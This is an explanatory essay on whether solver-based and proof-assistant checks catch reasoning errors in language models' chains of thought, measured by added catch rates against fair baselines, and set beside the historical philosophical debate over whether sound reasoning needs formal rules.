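# Whether formal checks catch reasoning errors that language models miss

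## What a formal check tests, and when it adds something

A large language model is a program, trained on a large body of human writing, that writes text one fragment at a time. Such models do better on hard questions when they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. These steps look like an argument a person might give, and they fail in the same ways. A step may rest on a factual error, or it may not follow from the steps before it. Sometimes the final answer is still right, so nobody looks for the mistake.

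One way to catch a model's reasoning errors is to have it re-read its reasoning without outside tools. Another is a formal check, in which a person or a program translates the argument into a formal language, where every symbol has one fixed meaning. A second program then tests the translation by fixed rules, so persuasive prose has no effect on the test. Whether the test catches mistakes that re-reading misses depends partly on what it can establish, which is a matter of logic, and partly on which mistakes other methods have already removed, which has to be measured.

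### From English to a verdict

In logic, an argument consists of premises (the statements it starts from) and a conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. Validity concerns the link between premises and conclusion, so an argument can be valid even if every statement in it is false.

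*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tests chains of thought for validity and illustrates it with this argument, slightly shortened here: A boy called Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with a parent. A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies for benefits. So Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023.

Formalization is the translation of such a text into formulas, and the word also covers the result. When a language model does the translating, the name is autoformalization. Charlie's premises come out roughly like this, with "age" meaning age in 2023:

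1. birth(Charlie) = 2005
2. lives-with-parent(Charlie)
3. for every x: age(x) ≤ 2023 − birth(x)
4. for every x: if age(x) < 21 and lives-with-parent(x), then qualifies(x)

Line 3 has no counterpart in the English, but human readers supply it without noticing. In the formal language, "birth" and "age" are only labels, so a formula has to connect them.

The test itself takes one more line, the negation of the conclusion:

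5. not qualifies(Charlie)

A solver now checks whether all five lines can be true together. It is a program that searches for values that make every formula true, or shows that none exist. Most of the work on language models uses *Z3*, from Microsoft Research. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) explains that *Z3* and similar solvers have two main parts. One handles "and", "or" and "not", and the other handles a special subject such as arithmetic. The logical part derives that if Charlie does not qualify, line 4 can hold only if he is 21 or over or does not live with a parent. Line 2 rules out the second possibility. The arithmetic part derives from lines 1 and 3 that he is at most 18, so he cannot be 21 or over. The solver therefore returns "unsat", for unsatisfiable.

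The solver's "no" shows that the argument is valid. A counterexample would be a situation in which lines 1 to 4 are true and the conclusion is false, which would make all five lines true. The solver has shown that no such situation exists. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this refutation test to each step of a model's reasoning. Microsoft's *Propositional Logic*, the official guide to Z3, uses it to prove that if p implies q and q implies r, then p implies r.

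Without line 3, the solver returns "sat" instead and can produce a situation that satisfies the remaining formulas, in which Charlie was born in 2005, is 50 in 2023, lives with a parent and does not qualify. This is impossible, but none of the remaining formulas rules it out. A checker that stopped there would reject a good argument, which counts as a false alarm. To avoid this, the system of Feng and colleagues asks a language model for the missing premises and then lists them, so that a reader can see what the argument assumes.

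A second run, with the claim itself in place of its negation, gives more information. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) describes this pair of checks, which together sort any claim into one of four cases.

| Premises plus the claim | Premises plus its negation | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| satisfiable | unsatisfiable | the claim follows | Charlie qualifies |
| unsatisfiable | satisfiable | the premises contradict the claim | Charlie does not qualify |
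| satisfiable | satisfiable | the premises leave the claim open | Charlie is at most 15 |
| unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable | the premises contradict one another | any claim, if Charlie has two years of birth |

The result in the bottom row can be mistaken for a proof. If a translator records both 2005 and 2006 as Charlie's year of birth, no situation satisfies the premises, so adding the negation of any conclusion still gives "unsat", and every conclusion passes the refutation test. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore require a separate check that the premises can all be true together before an "unsat" counts as proof. They also allow for runs that end without a verdict because the solver returns "unknown", runs out of time or fails to read the formulas.

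In the third row, Feng and colleagues wrongly say that their system would report "Charlie is at most 15" as a contradiction. Line 3 sets a maximum of 18 for his age but no minimum, so an age of 14 satisfies all the formulas. People see at once that the claim is false because they know that someone's age can't be three years less than the difference in dates, but the solver has only the maximum. If the researchers who designed the formulas can read more into them than they contain, users can too.

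A solver has to find the refutation itself, and it often runs out of time on difficult mathematics. With a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, a person or a model writes the whole proof in the assistant's language, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects it. The guarantee rests on the kernel, so it doesn't matter whether the proof came from a mathematician or from a model's guess. Both kinds of formal checker work only on formulas, not on the English text. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, suggest using Lean as an independent check on arguments that language models have judged, and they add that someone would still have to compare the formal statements with the original problems. A formalization is faithful if it keeps the meaning of the text, and if it doesn't, the checker can give a correct verdict on the wrong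 argument.

### True, valid, correct as written

Suppose line 4 instead read "for every x: if age(x) < 21, then not qualifies(x)", and the argument concluded that Charlie does not qualify. Lines 1 and 3 still make him at most 18, so under the new rule he does not qualify. This contradicts the negated conclusion, that he does qualify, and the solver again returns "unsat". The argument is valid, but its conclusion is false, because the actual rule grants benefits to children like Charlie. Nothing in the solver's input could have revealed this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an argument "sound" only if it is valid and its premises are true, and the truth of the premises has to be established from another source, such as a document, a measurement, or a person who knows.

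A check can test whether the conclusion is true, whether it follows from the stated premises, or whether each step of the written argument is correct. The answers can differ, as in Charlie's case. Suppose a model writes that Charlie was born in 2005, so he is at most 15 in 2023, so he is under 21, and since he lives with a parent he qualifies. The conclusion is true and follows from the original premises, so a solver given only those premises and the conclusion will confirm it. But the written argument is wrong because "at most 15" does not follow from the premises, and only a check of each step would catch that error.

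Gupta and colleagues measured the gap between reaching the right answer and giving a sound argument for it. Their system rewrites a model's answer as a series of justified steps and has a language model judge them. In this test, the judge was the same model that gave the answer, and no formal checker was used. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the system accepted 105 answers, of which 92 (87.6%) matched the answer key. Outside models that saw the accepted reasoning without the key approved only 61.0% to 67.6% of it, depending on how the researchers combined the judgments. The outside auditor that read all 105 arguments rejected 25 that had reached the right answer, which a test that scores only final answers would have counted as successes. Some of those rejections may be mistakes, since the auditor was itself a language model and worked from a shortened version of the steps.

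### The added catch rate

A formal checker is useful to someone who already has the model's own check only if it finds errors which that check has missed. The quantity to measure is therefore

added catch rate = P(checker flags the argument | the argument is wrong and the own check passed it).

In an invented example, a model writes 1,000 arguments, 100 of which contain a step that does not follow. The model's own check finds 60 of those 100 and, for simplicity, rejects none of the 900 correct ones. The formal checker, working alone, would find 70.

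The number of new errors the checker finds depends on how many of its 70 the model had already found. If the 70 include all 60 that the model found, the checker adds 10. If they include all 40 that the model missed, it adds 40. If the two err independently, so that the checker is just as likely to find an error the model missed as one it found, the checker adds 70% of the 40, which is 28.

False alarms change the picture again. Let the checker also reject 90 of the 900 correct arguments, perhaps because of a missing line 3.

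| Overlap between the two checks | New errors found, of 40 | Added catch rate | Real errors among the checker's alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| as large as possible | 10 | 25% | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| independent | 28 | 70% | 28 of 118 (24%) |
| as small as possible | 40 | 100% | 40 of 130 (31%) |

In the middle row the checker catches most of the surviving errors, and three of its four alarms are still false. There is no contradiction in this. The chance of an alarm given an error and the chance of an error given an alarm are different quantities, and Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, keep separate scores for them when they study how coding agents test their own work. (The invented 60% is close to the 61.43% of wrong solutions that their ten agents caught, though those agents could run tests.)

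*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines verifier gain as the share of correct items among those a verifier accepts, minus the share before any filtering. The model starts at 90.0% correct. After its own check, 940 arguments remain and 95.7% of them are correct, a gain of 5.7 points. After the formal checker, in the independent case, 822 remain and 98.5% are correct, which adds another 2.8 points. The formal checker removes 28 errors but also rejects 90 correct arguments, which may be acceptable for a legal opinion but probably isn't for homework hints.

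As models improve, a smaller share of the formal checker's alarms point to real errors. Suppose a model errs in 10 arguments out of 1,000 and every other rate stays the same. The model's own check misses four of those errors, and the formal checker catches about three of the four but also rejects 99 correct arguments. Only about 3% of its alarms are then real, even though its catch rate and false-alarm rate haven't changed. A checker for a strong model therefore needs a very low false-alarm rate, or people will stop reading its alarms.

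This calculation assumes that the two checks are independent, and there is good reason to doubt that. If a model misreads a document and then formalizes it, the same misreading can enter the formulas. Suppose 20 of the 100 errors arise this way and neither check can detect them. The model's 60 catches and the checker's 70 then all come from the other 80 errors. The model's own check misses 20 of those 80, and the checker catches seven-eighths of these 20, or 17 or 18. The added catch rate drops from 70% to about 44%, even though each check still catches the same total number of errors. For the same reason, *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) separates out such shared blind spots before combining the detection rates of several critics.

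*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a case from ordinary software. A satellite catalogue used two programs, written in different languages and with different data structures, to confirm seven published counts. The programs agreed on all seven, but three counts were wrong, one of them more than fourfold, because both programs imported the same table of definitions, which was based on a misreading of the source. Comparing the programs' results could catch a coding mistake in one of them, but not a mistake in the definitions they shared.

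### What to compare it with

If a study reports only how many errors the checker flags (70 in the example), the added catch rate could be anywhere from 25% to 100%. A fair test needs to run the model alone to count the errors, then have the model check the same arguments to see which errors remain.

A test of formal checks also needs to control for cost. Formalizing an argument takes extra calls to a language model, often many, and the same money could be spent on asking the model the question several more times and keeping the most common answer. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) notes that a method in which the model criticises and rewrites its answer three times makes seven calls instead of one, so it should be compared with a vote among as many fresh attempts as the same budget allows. Mirzaei counted all tokens (the fragments of text that models write and providers charge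 for) and compared seven methods with repeated sampling at equal cost. None was reliably better in any of the 36 comparisons. The models were small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the methods did not include formal checks, so the result is stronger evidence that this baseline is needed than that solvers would also fail to beat it.

The experiment by Gupta and colleagues shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Their step-by-step judging was right 87.6% of the time, 31 points more than the model's first answers (56.3%), but it answered only 35% of the questions. It also used about as many output tokens as eight fresh attempts. When the researchers let eight attempts vote and kept only the 35% of questions with the strongest agreement, the vote was right 82.9% of the time. Judging was 4.8 points better than the vote, with a margin of error from 8.2 points worse to 18.5 points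 better.

Voting compares only final answers, so it can't distinguish a good argument from a bad one that reaches the same answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out that when a model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to settle on it. A formal checker might catch these errors, but so might a different language model, so the test needs to include one. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that on questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. This is encouraging for using a second model as a check, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that mistakes coincide more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so the overlap may be higher between today's strongest models.

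*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared ways of reviewing 30 pieces of code and technical writing with 150 planted errors. One review by the model that wrote the material plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, against 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from the second model's ability rather than its difference from the first. Song equalized the number of reviews but not the computation they used. A study that compares a formal checker only with a weak model's check of its own work may therefore credit the checker with finding errors that a stronger model would also have found.

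A fair comparison also gives every method the same material. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) did this for research claims with planted faults, giving a fixed-rule checker and language-model judges identical packets of evidence. The checker reached the correct verdict on all 504 packets and the better judge on 458, which is a real advantage for the checker, at least on planted faults. Neither raised a false alarm on the 19 packets without a fault, but 19 is too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A checker that wrongly rejects one correct argument in ten, like the hypothetical one above, would raise no false alarms on 19 correct arguments about 14% of the time.

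## The argument that sound reasoning needs no rules

Comparing a formal checker with a model's own check makes sense only if fixed rules can catch errors that judgement misses. According to an old argument in philosophy, rules add very little, because a person has to see how the parts of an argument connect before applying any rule to it. The best-known version is in John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689).

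Locke was attacking the syllogism, an argument in which two premises each link one term of the conclusion to a shared middle term. "Every human is an animal, every animal is alive, so every human is alive" is a syllogism with "animal" as the middle term. Aristotle had worked out which forms guarantee their conclusion, and many people in Locke's day thought the syllogism was the proper instrument of reason. Locke counted more than sixty ways to put three such statements together, only about fourteen of which guaranteed the conclusion.

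### Reasoning without the forms

Locke says that many people reason well without having heard of a syllogism, and that hardly anyone constructs one in private thought. If the syllogism were the only way to reason, nobody before Aristotle, and hardly anyone since, could have known anything by reasoning. Locke finds this absurd because he believes God did not make people "barely two-legged creatures" and leave it to Aristotle to make them rational. He concludes that the mind must have "a native faculty to perceive the coherence or incoherence of its ideas". Native reasoning, in this sense, means reaching a conclusion by a natural or trained ability, without consulting stated rules of inference.

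Locke gives the example of a country gentlewoman who has had a fever. Someone tells her that the wind is south-west and the sky is threatening, and she sees at once that she shouldn't go out in thin clothes. She has connected wind, cloud, rain, a wetting, a chill and a relapse, and Locke thinks a string of syllogisms would only have got in her way. None of her steps is guaranteed, since a south-west wind does not always bring rain. A solver given her premises as she holds them would find a situation in which she goes out and stays well, and would report that her conclusion does not follow. Locke himself says that syllogism is of little or no use where people have to weigh probabilities, as they do in a great deal of everyday reasoning.

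Locke also argues that people must see an inference before they can put it into a syllogism, because they can't choose a suitable middle term without seeing how it connects with the other two. His example is a longer chain that starts from the claim that God will punish people in another world, passes through just punishment, guilt and the power to have done otherwise, and ends with the claim that people can determine their own actions. Someone who sees each of these links already has the inference, and someone who doesn't can't arrange them in syllogisms, so either way the syllogism "comes too late to settle it". For the same reason, Locke adds, the rules of logic help people arrange proofs they already have but not find new ones, and never led anyone to Pythagoras's theorem.

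These arguments refute the claim that nobody can reason properly without syllogisms. Lu-Adler (2018), in *Logical Normativity and Rational Agency*, argues that this claim was Locke's real target, and that critics who accuse him of not understanding logic have missed this. But Locke's examples, including the gentlewoman who is right about the weather, are all of people reasoning well. He says that the mind easily perceives a connection "where it really is". This does not establish how often the mind perceives a connection where there is none, and a checker is useful only in those cases.

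### The fallacy in fine language

Locke grants that people sometimes use a syllogism to expose a fallacy hidden in a rhetorical flourish, but he then withdraws most of this concession. He argues that the form reveals the fallacy only to people who have studied the forms and understand why some are safe and others aren't. Everyone else trusts their teachers, which he considers belief rather than knowledge. Locke once credited syllogisms with detecting these fallacies himself, but after looking more closely he decided that a simpler method exposes them. Readers who remove the decorative ideas and set the remaining ones in order can see the gap in the argument, whether or not they know any logic.

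Locke's alternative to formal rules has more in common with them than he thinks. He would rewrite the argument so that only the claims it depends on remain, and then judge the result. The rewriting is close to what a translator does in preparing an argument for a solver. By recommending it, Locke accepts that people judge an argument less well in its original prose than they could. He and a defender of formal checks disagree only about whether a person or a fixed rule should judge the stripped version.

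Locke argues that people can see faulty reasoning without formal rules, and gives the example of a man unskilled in syllogism who saw through a long, plausible speech at first hearing, though it had misled others who were better trained. Locke doesn't say how many other speeches misled the man or how many good ones he dismissed, so the example doesn't show whether he recognized bad reasoning or just distrusted long speeches.

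Locke has another objection that is harder to answer. People can put a fallacy into the form of a syllogism, so something other than the syllogism has to discover it. Anyone with Aristotle's list can identify a bad form, but the list doesn't help when a word changes its meaning between the premises. "Every bank has water beside it, her savings are in a bank, so her savings have water beside them" has a valid form if "bank" means one thing throughout. If someone translating the argument into symbols uses the same symbol for both kinds of bank, any formal checker will accept it.

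### Leibniz on long arguments

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the German philosopher and mathematician, answered Locke point by point in *New Essays*, which he finished at about the time of Locke's death in 1704. Bennett explains in *Leibniz's New Essays* that Leibniz left the work unpublished partly because he had hoped Locke would reply. Leibniz agrees with Locke that reason is the faculty that perceives how truths are connected, but he has less confidence in how well it works unaided.

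He soon stops defending the classroom syllogism and accepts, as Lu-Adler reports, that the scholastic manner of arguing can produce "prolixity and confusion". He defends the argument in good form, by which he means any reasoning that reaches its conclusion by virtue of its form, with nothing left for the reader to supply. Well-kept accounts and algebraic calculations both meet this definition. A bookkeeper adding up a column only has to carry out the procedure correctly, because it has already been settled that addition is a sound way to find a total.

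With accounts and algebra on the list, Locke's position is harder to defend, because he admires algebra. In the same chapter he calls it a "great instrument" of human sagacity, and says that before its discovery people were amazed that the ancients could have found some of their proofs. Algebra consists largely of rules for rearranging symbols. If it helps people find proofs, Locke's claim that rules cannot do this holds for the syllogism but not for rules in general.

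Leibniz hoped to extend the method far beyond mathematics. *The Logic of Leibniz* (Couturat, 2012) quotes his plan for a universal writing in which people could "calculate in every sort of matter". Part of the plan worked, since his algebra of concepts is deductively equivalent to the Boolean algebra of sets (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Leibniz*). The operations of Boolean algebra match the "and", "or" and "not" that a solver handles.

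He wanted good form mainly because the mind cannot always see whether one thing follows from another. Lu-Adler reports that he thought readers were too easily impressed, especially in other people's arguments, by steps that rest on an unstated premise that only looks evident. Locke comes close to agreeing when he discusses long proofs. He says that a reasoner must remember each link exactly while examining the next, so the danger of a mistake grows with the number of links, and even able people need to go over such a proof more than once.

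If a reasoner gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, a 100-step argument is free of errors only about 37% of the time. This can be true even when every step is as plain as Locke requires. Locke's remedy is to look again, using the same faculty that made the errors. Leibniz would have the reasoner write the argument so that anyone can test each step against a rule settled beforehand.

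Leibniz had some experience to support his case for formal argument. Couturat recounts that he and the physicist Denis Papin disagreed about how to measure the force of a moving body, and failed to understand each other until they argued in formal syllogisms. They reached agreement after the twelfth or thirteenth. The account rests on a letter by Leibniz, who was not a neutral witness. The improvement might also have come from writing slowly and leaving nothing out, which Locke would have recommended too.

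Mathematics also has an easier test. Leibniz remarks in *The True Method* that he can expose a false theorem by a calculation without seeing its proof. For example, someone might claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The claim holds for every n from 0 to 39, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41, so any proof of it must contain an error. Such a calculation tests whether the conclusion is true, and it can refute a claim but not prove it. This claim passed forty checks before failing, and a false claim with rarer exceptions would pass many more.

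Valid forms also don't protect a reasoner who misapplies them. Couturat quotes Leibniz as finding "a type of infallibility" in the syllogism, provided one knows how to use it well and has the opportunity. Yet at nineteen, in a treatise on these forms, Leibniz derived "some B is not A" from "some A is not B" and gave the argument the name of a valid form. By that reasoning, since some animals are not dogs, some dogs are not animals. Given an example like this, people can see the error immediately by their native faculty. Couturat found it by applying the rules. The terms are in the order of the third figure (one of the four standard arrangements), where no valid syllogism has that combination of premises and conclusion.

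### Rules as source, rules as test

Separating two uses of a rule resolves much of the dispute. A reasoner can consult a rule to find the next step, or someone can use it to check a step that was reached another way, perhaps by insight or a lucky guess. Locke's gentlewoman, his point about the people who lived before Aristotle and his argument about order all show that reasoners don't usually get their steps from rules. These arguments have no bearing on whether a rule would catch a mistake afterwards.

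Lu-Adler similarly distinguishes directive norms, which guide a person's thinking, from evaluative norms, which are used to assess an inference. On her reading, Leibniz shows how the rules of logic can serve as evaluative norms but leaves open Locke's question about using them to direct one's thoughts. A person could accept all of Leibniz's account of testing inferences and still see no reason to think in syllogisms.

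Leibniz, however, held that the rules are at work even in people who have never heard of them, and that they are as necessary to thought as muscles and tendons are to walking. If so, Locke's gentlewoman follows rules without knowing it. Locke could call this speculation, since nobody observes the unconscious rules at work. Their disagreement doesn't affect formal checking, because a checker examines only the written argument.

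Locke's objections about probability and shifting meanings are different because they concern tests. A rule of deduction can reject good advice about the weather because the advice is only probable, and it can accept a bad argument about banks because the word "bank" changes meaning partway through. Both objections limit what a formal check can cover, and the translator has to deal with them before the checker starts.

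### Mill: the premise already contains the conclusion

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill argued that the general premise of a syllogism assumes what the argument is meant to prove, which seems to make the syllogism useless. One example is the argument that all men are mortal, the Duke of Wellington is a man, and so the Duke of Wellington is mortal. The duke was still alive when Mill wrote, and anyone who doubted that he was mortal could not justifiably be certain that all men were, since he was one of them. Mill thought the real evidence was the deaths of many particular people, and that the general statement was only a convenient record of what that evidence supports.

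Some general premises are rules rather than records of past cases. A legislature laid down the benefits rule in Charlie's case, so an official who applies it to Charlie is not arguing in a circle. Mill recognised this kind of case. Even where the premises do contain the conclusion, people may not notice it. Euclid's axioms contain his theorems, in the sense that nobody can consistently accept the axioms and deny the theorems, yet deriving the theorems took centuries of work.

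Moreover, a test of validity should look for containment, because an argument is invalid if its conclusion goes beyond its premises. Mill himself agreed. He denied that people usually reason by syllogism, but said the form is valuable because any reasoning can be set out in it, and setting out an inconclusive argument this way makes the flaw visible.

Mill retells advice that Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century judge, is said to have given to a man of good practical sense who had become governor of a colony and had to sit as a judge without legal training. The advice was to give his decisions boldly, because they would probably be right, but never to give his reasons, because they would almost certainly be wrong. A language model's chain of thought can be like the governor's reasons. A check of each written step would rightly reject it, but the model's answer might still be correct.

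### Carroll: the rule that never compels

In 1895 Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford as Charles Dodgson, published a short dialogue, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. It starts from an argument in three lines:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: So those two sides are equal to each other.

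The Tortoise accepts A and B but asks why he must accept Z. Achilles persuades him to accept C, the statement that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise then asks why he must accept Z now that he accepts A, B and C. Achilles offers D, the statement that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. This can go on forever, because however many such statements the Tortoise accepts, he can still decline to conclude Z.

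The usual reply is that Achilles goes wrong when he adds C as a premise. A rule of inference permits him to write Z after A and B, but he treats it as one more thing to believe. Formal systems keep rules of inference separate from axioms. A system with axioms but no rules proves nothing beyond its axioms, however many it has.

So Carroll supports Locke on the point that no reasoner can get every step by consulting a stated rule. Applying the rule is itself a step, so a reasoner must take some steps without consulting one. The argument concerns the source of reasoning and would hold even if people never made mistakes. It poses no problem for the kernel of a proof assistant, because the program carries out the step without having to be persuaded.

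Lewis Carroll's tortoise could read the checker's verdict and still refuse to conclude that the proof is correct, so the user of a checker needs some reasoning of their own. But the user's step is always the same short one, from "the checker accepted this" to "this follows", and it is much easier to get right than the hundred steps the checker went through.

### Hume: who checks the check?

David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), presents a regress that does threaten the use of rules to test reasoning. He says that the rules of mathematics are certain but the people who apply them are fallible, so a careful reasoner must ask how likely it is that he has made a mistake. His answer is another fallible judgement, so he must ask how likely that judgement is to be mistaken, and so on without end. Hume argues that each new doubt reduces the original confidence until none is left.

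The last step does not follow. Suppose a clerk is 90% sure of a total but suspects that this figure may itself be wrong. The right figure could be higher as easily as lower, and if the possibilities balance, the clerk should remain 90% sure. Even if every doubt did lower the figure, the doubts might shrink fast enough to leave most of the clerk's confidence intact. If the first doubt leaves 90% of that confidence, the second 99% of what remains, the third 99.9%, and so on forever, the clerk keeps about 89% of the original confidence and ends up about 80% sure. Confidence falls to zero only if the doubts do not shrink in this way, and Hume gives no good reason to expect that.

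Hume does not think that anyone ends in total doubt. Nature makes people go on believing, he says, because the mind can't keep up such strained reflections. He also says that merchants with long accounts lay out their books so that errors show up, rather than relying on the certainty of arithmetic. This gives them a higher probability of being right than the accountant's skill alone could. In double-entry bookkeeping, for instance, every sum appears once as a debit and once as a credit, so the two totals must agree. The same clerk makes both entries, but a slip in adding one column is unlikely to recur in the other. However, if he misreads a receipt and enters the wrong sum on both sides, the totals will still agree.

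Hume's doubt applies to the native faculty of reasoning at least as much as to rules, since it begins from the fallibility of the people who apply them. His argument shows that no verdict from a formal check is beyond question, because the checking program might have a bug or the translation might be unfaithful. The check can still be worth running, just as merchants still have good reason to balance their books.

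### Can a rule correct the judgements it came from?

Locke briefly raises a deeper objection, that Aristotle had to see which forms of argument were valid "by the visible agreement of ideas" rather than learning it from the forms themselves. If the rules got their authority from this natural ability, it is not obvious how they could ever correct it.

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman accepted the first half of this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). People justify a particular inference by showing that it fits the rules, and they justify the rules by showing that they fit the inferences people accept. People amend a rule if it permits an inference they are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. Goodman admitted that justifying rules and inferences by each other is circular, but he thought the circle harmless because either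 can be used to correct the other.

Logicians made such an adjustment to the syllogism because of a kind of case that its earlier users had set aside. Couturat sets out the 24 valid forms that Leibniz counted, six in each of the four figures, a symmetry that pleased Leibniz and seemed to him a mark of truth. In the form traditionally called Darapti, all A are B and all A are C, so some B are C. This can fail when no A exists. All unicorns have horns and all unicorns are horses, but it does not follow that some horned things are horses. In modern logic, both premises are true if there are no unicorns, so Darapti is invalid, as are eight other forms on the list that need the same unstated assumption of existence.

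A rule can also rightly overturn judgements. Locke unintentionally explains how when he compares reasoning to measuring with a yardstick. A man learns that two houses standing apart are equally long by holding the same yard against each. Locke wants to show how a middle idea connects two others, but the comparison also shows how judgement can produce something more accurate than itself. People check a yardstick by eye, laying it against another yard, where even a small difference is easy to see. They then use it on houses, whose lengths are hard to compare by eye. The yardstick is more accurate than the eye on houses, even though its accuracy depends on checks made by eye, because people made those checks under the best conditions.

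Leibniz treated the syllogistic forms in the same way. One example is the argument that every doctor here has a licence, some of the staff have no licence, and so some of the staff are not doctors. Many people would have to think about it before accepting it. Leibniz's method, which Couturat traces back to the sixteenth-century logician Ramus, is to suppose that the conclusion is false, so that all the staff are doctors. Since every doctor here has a licence, all the staff have one, which contradicts the second premise. The only form anyone needs to recognise here is the plainest one, "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". (The solver in Charlie's case also denied the conclusion and looked for a contradiction.) Leibniz used this method and a few other devices to derive the rest of his list from four forms.

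Repetition also helps. Suppose a person is right nine times out of ten about whether a certain form of argument is valid, and that their errors are independent. If they judge it nine times, the majority verdict will be wrong less than once in a thousand times. Someone who writes that verdict down as a rule and follows it will be right more often than someone who relies on a single judgement each time.

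So a rule abstracted from judgements can be more reliable than the judgements themselves, provided that their errors are random or occur mainly in long and difficult cases. If people make the same mistake in easy cases, the rule will contain it. Darapti survived for so long because its users shared an assumption, and more such users would not have exposed it. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett made this argument against Goodman in 1980. A gambler's rule that a run of losses makes a win more likely may agree perfectly with his particular judgements even though both are wrong.

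Even perfect rules of logic also have a limit, which the American philosopher Gilbert Harman spent much of his career pointing out. They determine which statements follow from which, but not what a person should believe. Suppose a woman believes that the corner shop is open every Monday and that today is Monday, and then finds the shop shut. These three things can't all be true, but logic doesn't determine whether she should give up her belief about the shop or her belief about the day, and it certainly doesn't require her to conclude that the shop is open. Harman adds that a person who drew every conclusion that follows from her beliefs would fill her mind with trivialities. Lu-Adler cites an article of his whose title states in full his view that logic and the theory of reasoning are two different things.

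Harman is again talking about rules as a source, here of beliefs, and a checker can work without settling whether they are one. But his point matters once a solver reports that a model's conclusion contradicts its premises. The mistake may be in the conclusion, a premise or the translation, and the rule doesn't determine which. That judgment usually falls to the same native reasoning that made the mistake.

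### The reliability that Locke takes for granted

A reasoner can do without both stated rules and tests only if they seldom see a connection where there is none. Locke knows that people often make this mistake. He writes that the mind is "very forward to make inferences", especially when it wants to know more or favours an opinion it already holds. His definition of inferring, "to see or suppose such a connexion", covers both seeing a link and only supposing one. The argument works only if reasoners can tell which they are doing without an outside check. Locke advises slowing down and laying the ideas out in order. This is good advice, but someone who follows it and is still mistaken will feel just as sure as someone who is right.

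His advice rests on the belief that God gave people a mind that can reason. Without that belief, the reliability of human reasoning has to be tested, and people do not always do well when tested against stated rules. Lu-Adler cites Kant's related complaint that neither Locke nor Leibniz could establish the authority of logic by describing the human mind. Even a complete description of how a mind works does not show that it works correctly.

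A language model can produce a good argument without looking up rules, but this does not show that sound reasoning can do without them. Locke's best evidence was that nobody had taught the gentlewoman logic, whereas a model's training text includes logic textbooks and a great many worked proofs. The model's successes fit Leibniz's picture, in which a reasoner relies on principles without having them in mind, at least as well as they fit something like Locke's faculty.

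Training also gives no general reason to expect the reliability that Locke assumed. Developers may train a model to predict what people write, which includes many bad arguments, or reward it for correct final answers, which it can sometimes reach through a false step. The outside auditor's rejections in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues suggest that a model's approval of its own steps is not enough evidence that they are sound.

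Training could in principle justify the assumption that a model reasons soundly. A developer could check the model's proofs with a proof assistant during training and reward only those that pass. The finished model might then reason very well without consulting any rule, because its training used rules to test its proofs. Its record would be good evidence only for arguments similar in subject and length to those it had practised on, and weak evidence for a legal argument in ordinary English, where no proof assistant had checked its attempts.

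Locke closes his case by comparing formal rules to spectacles. He says that some people need spectacles but should not claim that nobody can see clearly without them, and that everyone knows what best suits his own sight. The last claim is weak, because people with poor eyesight often don't know they have it if the world has always looked that way to them. An optician finds out by asking them to read letters that she already knows. Similarly, to learn whether a model needs a formal checker, someone has to give it arguments with known faults, including some that look sound, and count how many it accepts.

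## Stated rules against trained judgement in people and models

In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) studied belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, whether or not the conclusion follows. They asked students to judge whether arguments were valid. Some valid arguments had unbelievable conclusions, and some invalid ones had believable conclusions.

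### Belief bias in people

All the arguments in the first experiment had premises of the kind "no A are B" and "some C are B". These imply that some C are not A, but not that some A are not C. For example, no puppies are adults and some dogs are adults, but every puppy is a dog. The experimenters could make either conclusion sound true or false by choosing which words stood for A and C. The table shows one of their four topics, slightly reworded, with the acceptance rates for all four topics combined.

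| Argument | Valid? | Believable conclusion? | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | yes | yes | 92% |
| No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | yes | no | 46% |
| No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | no | yes | 92% |
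| No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | no | no | 8% |

Each of the 24 students judged one argument of each kind, set in a short passage that read like a news article. The instructions told them to assume that the passage was true and to answer yes only if the conclusion necessarily followed. The students were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed, but only 27% of the time when the two conflicted, which is worse than chance. They still took some account of logic, accepting far more valid arguments than invalid ones when the conclusions were unbelievable, but they didn't distinguish between the two at all when the conclusions were believable.

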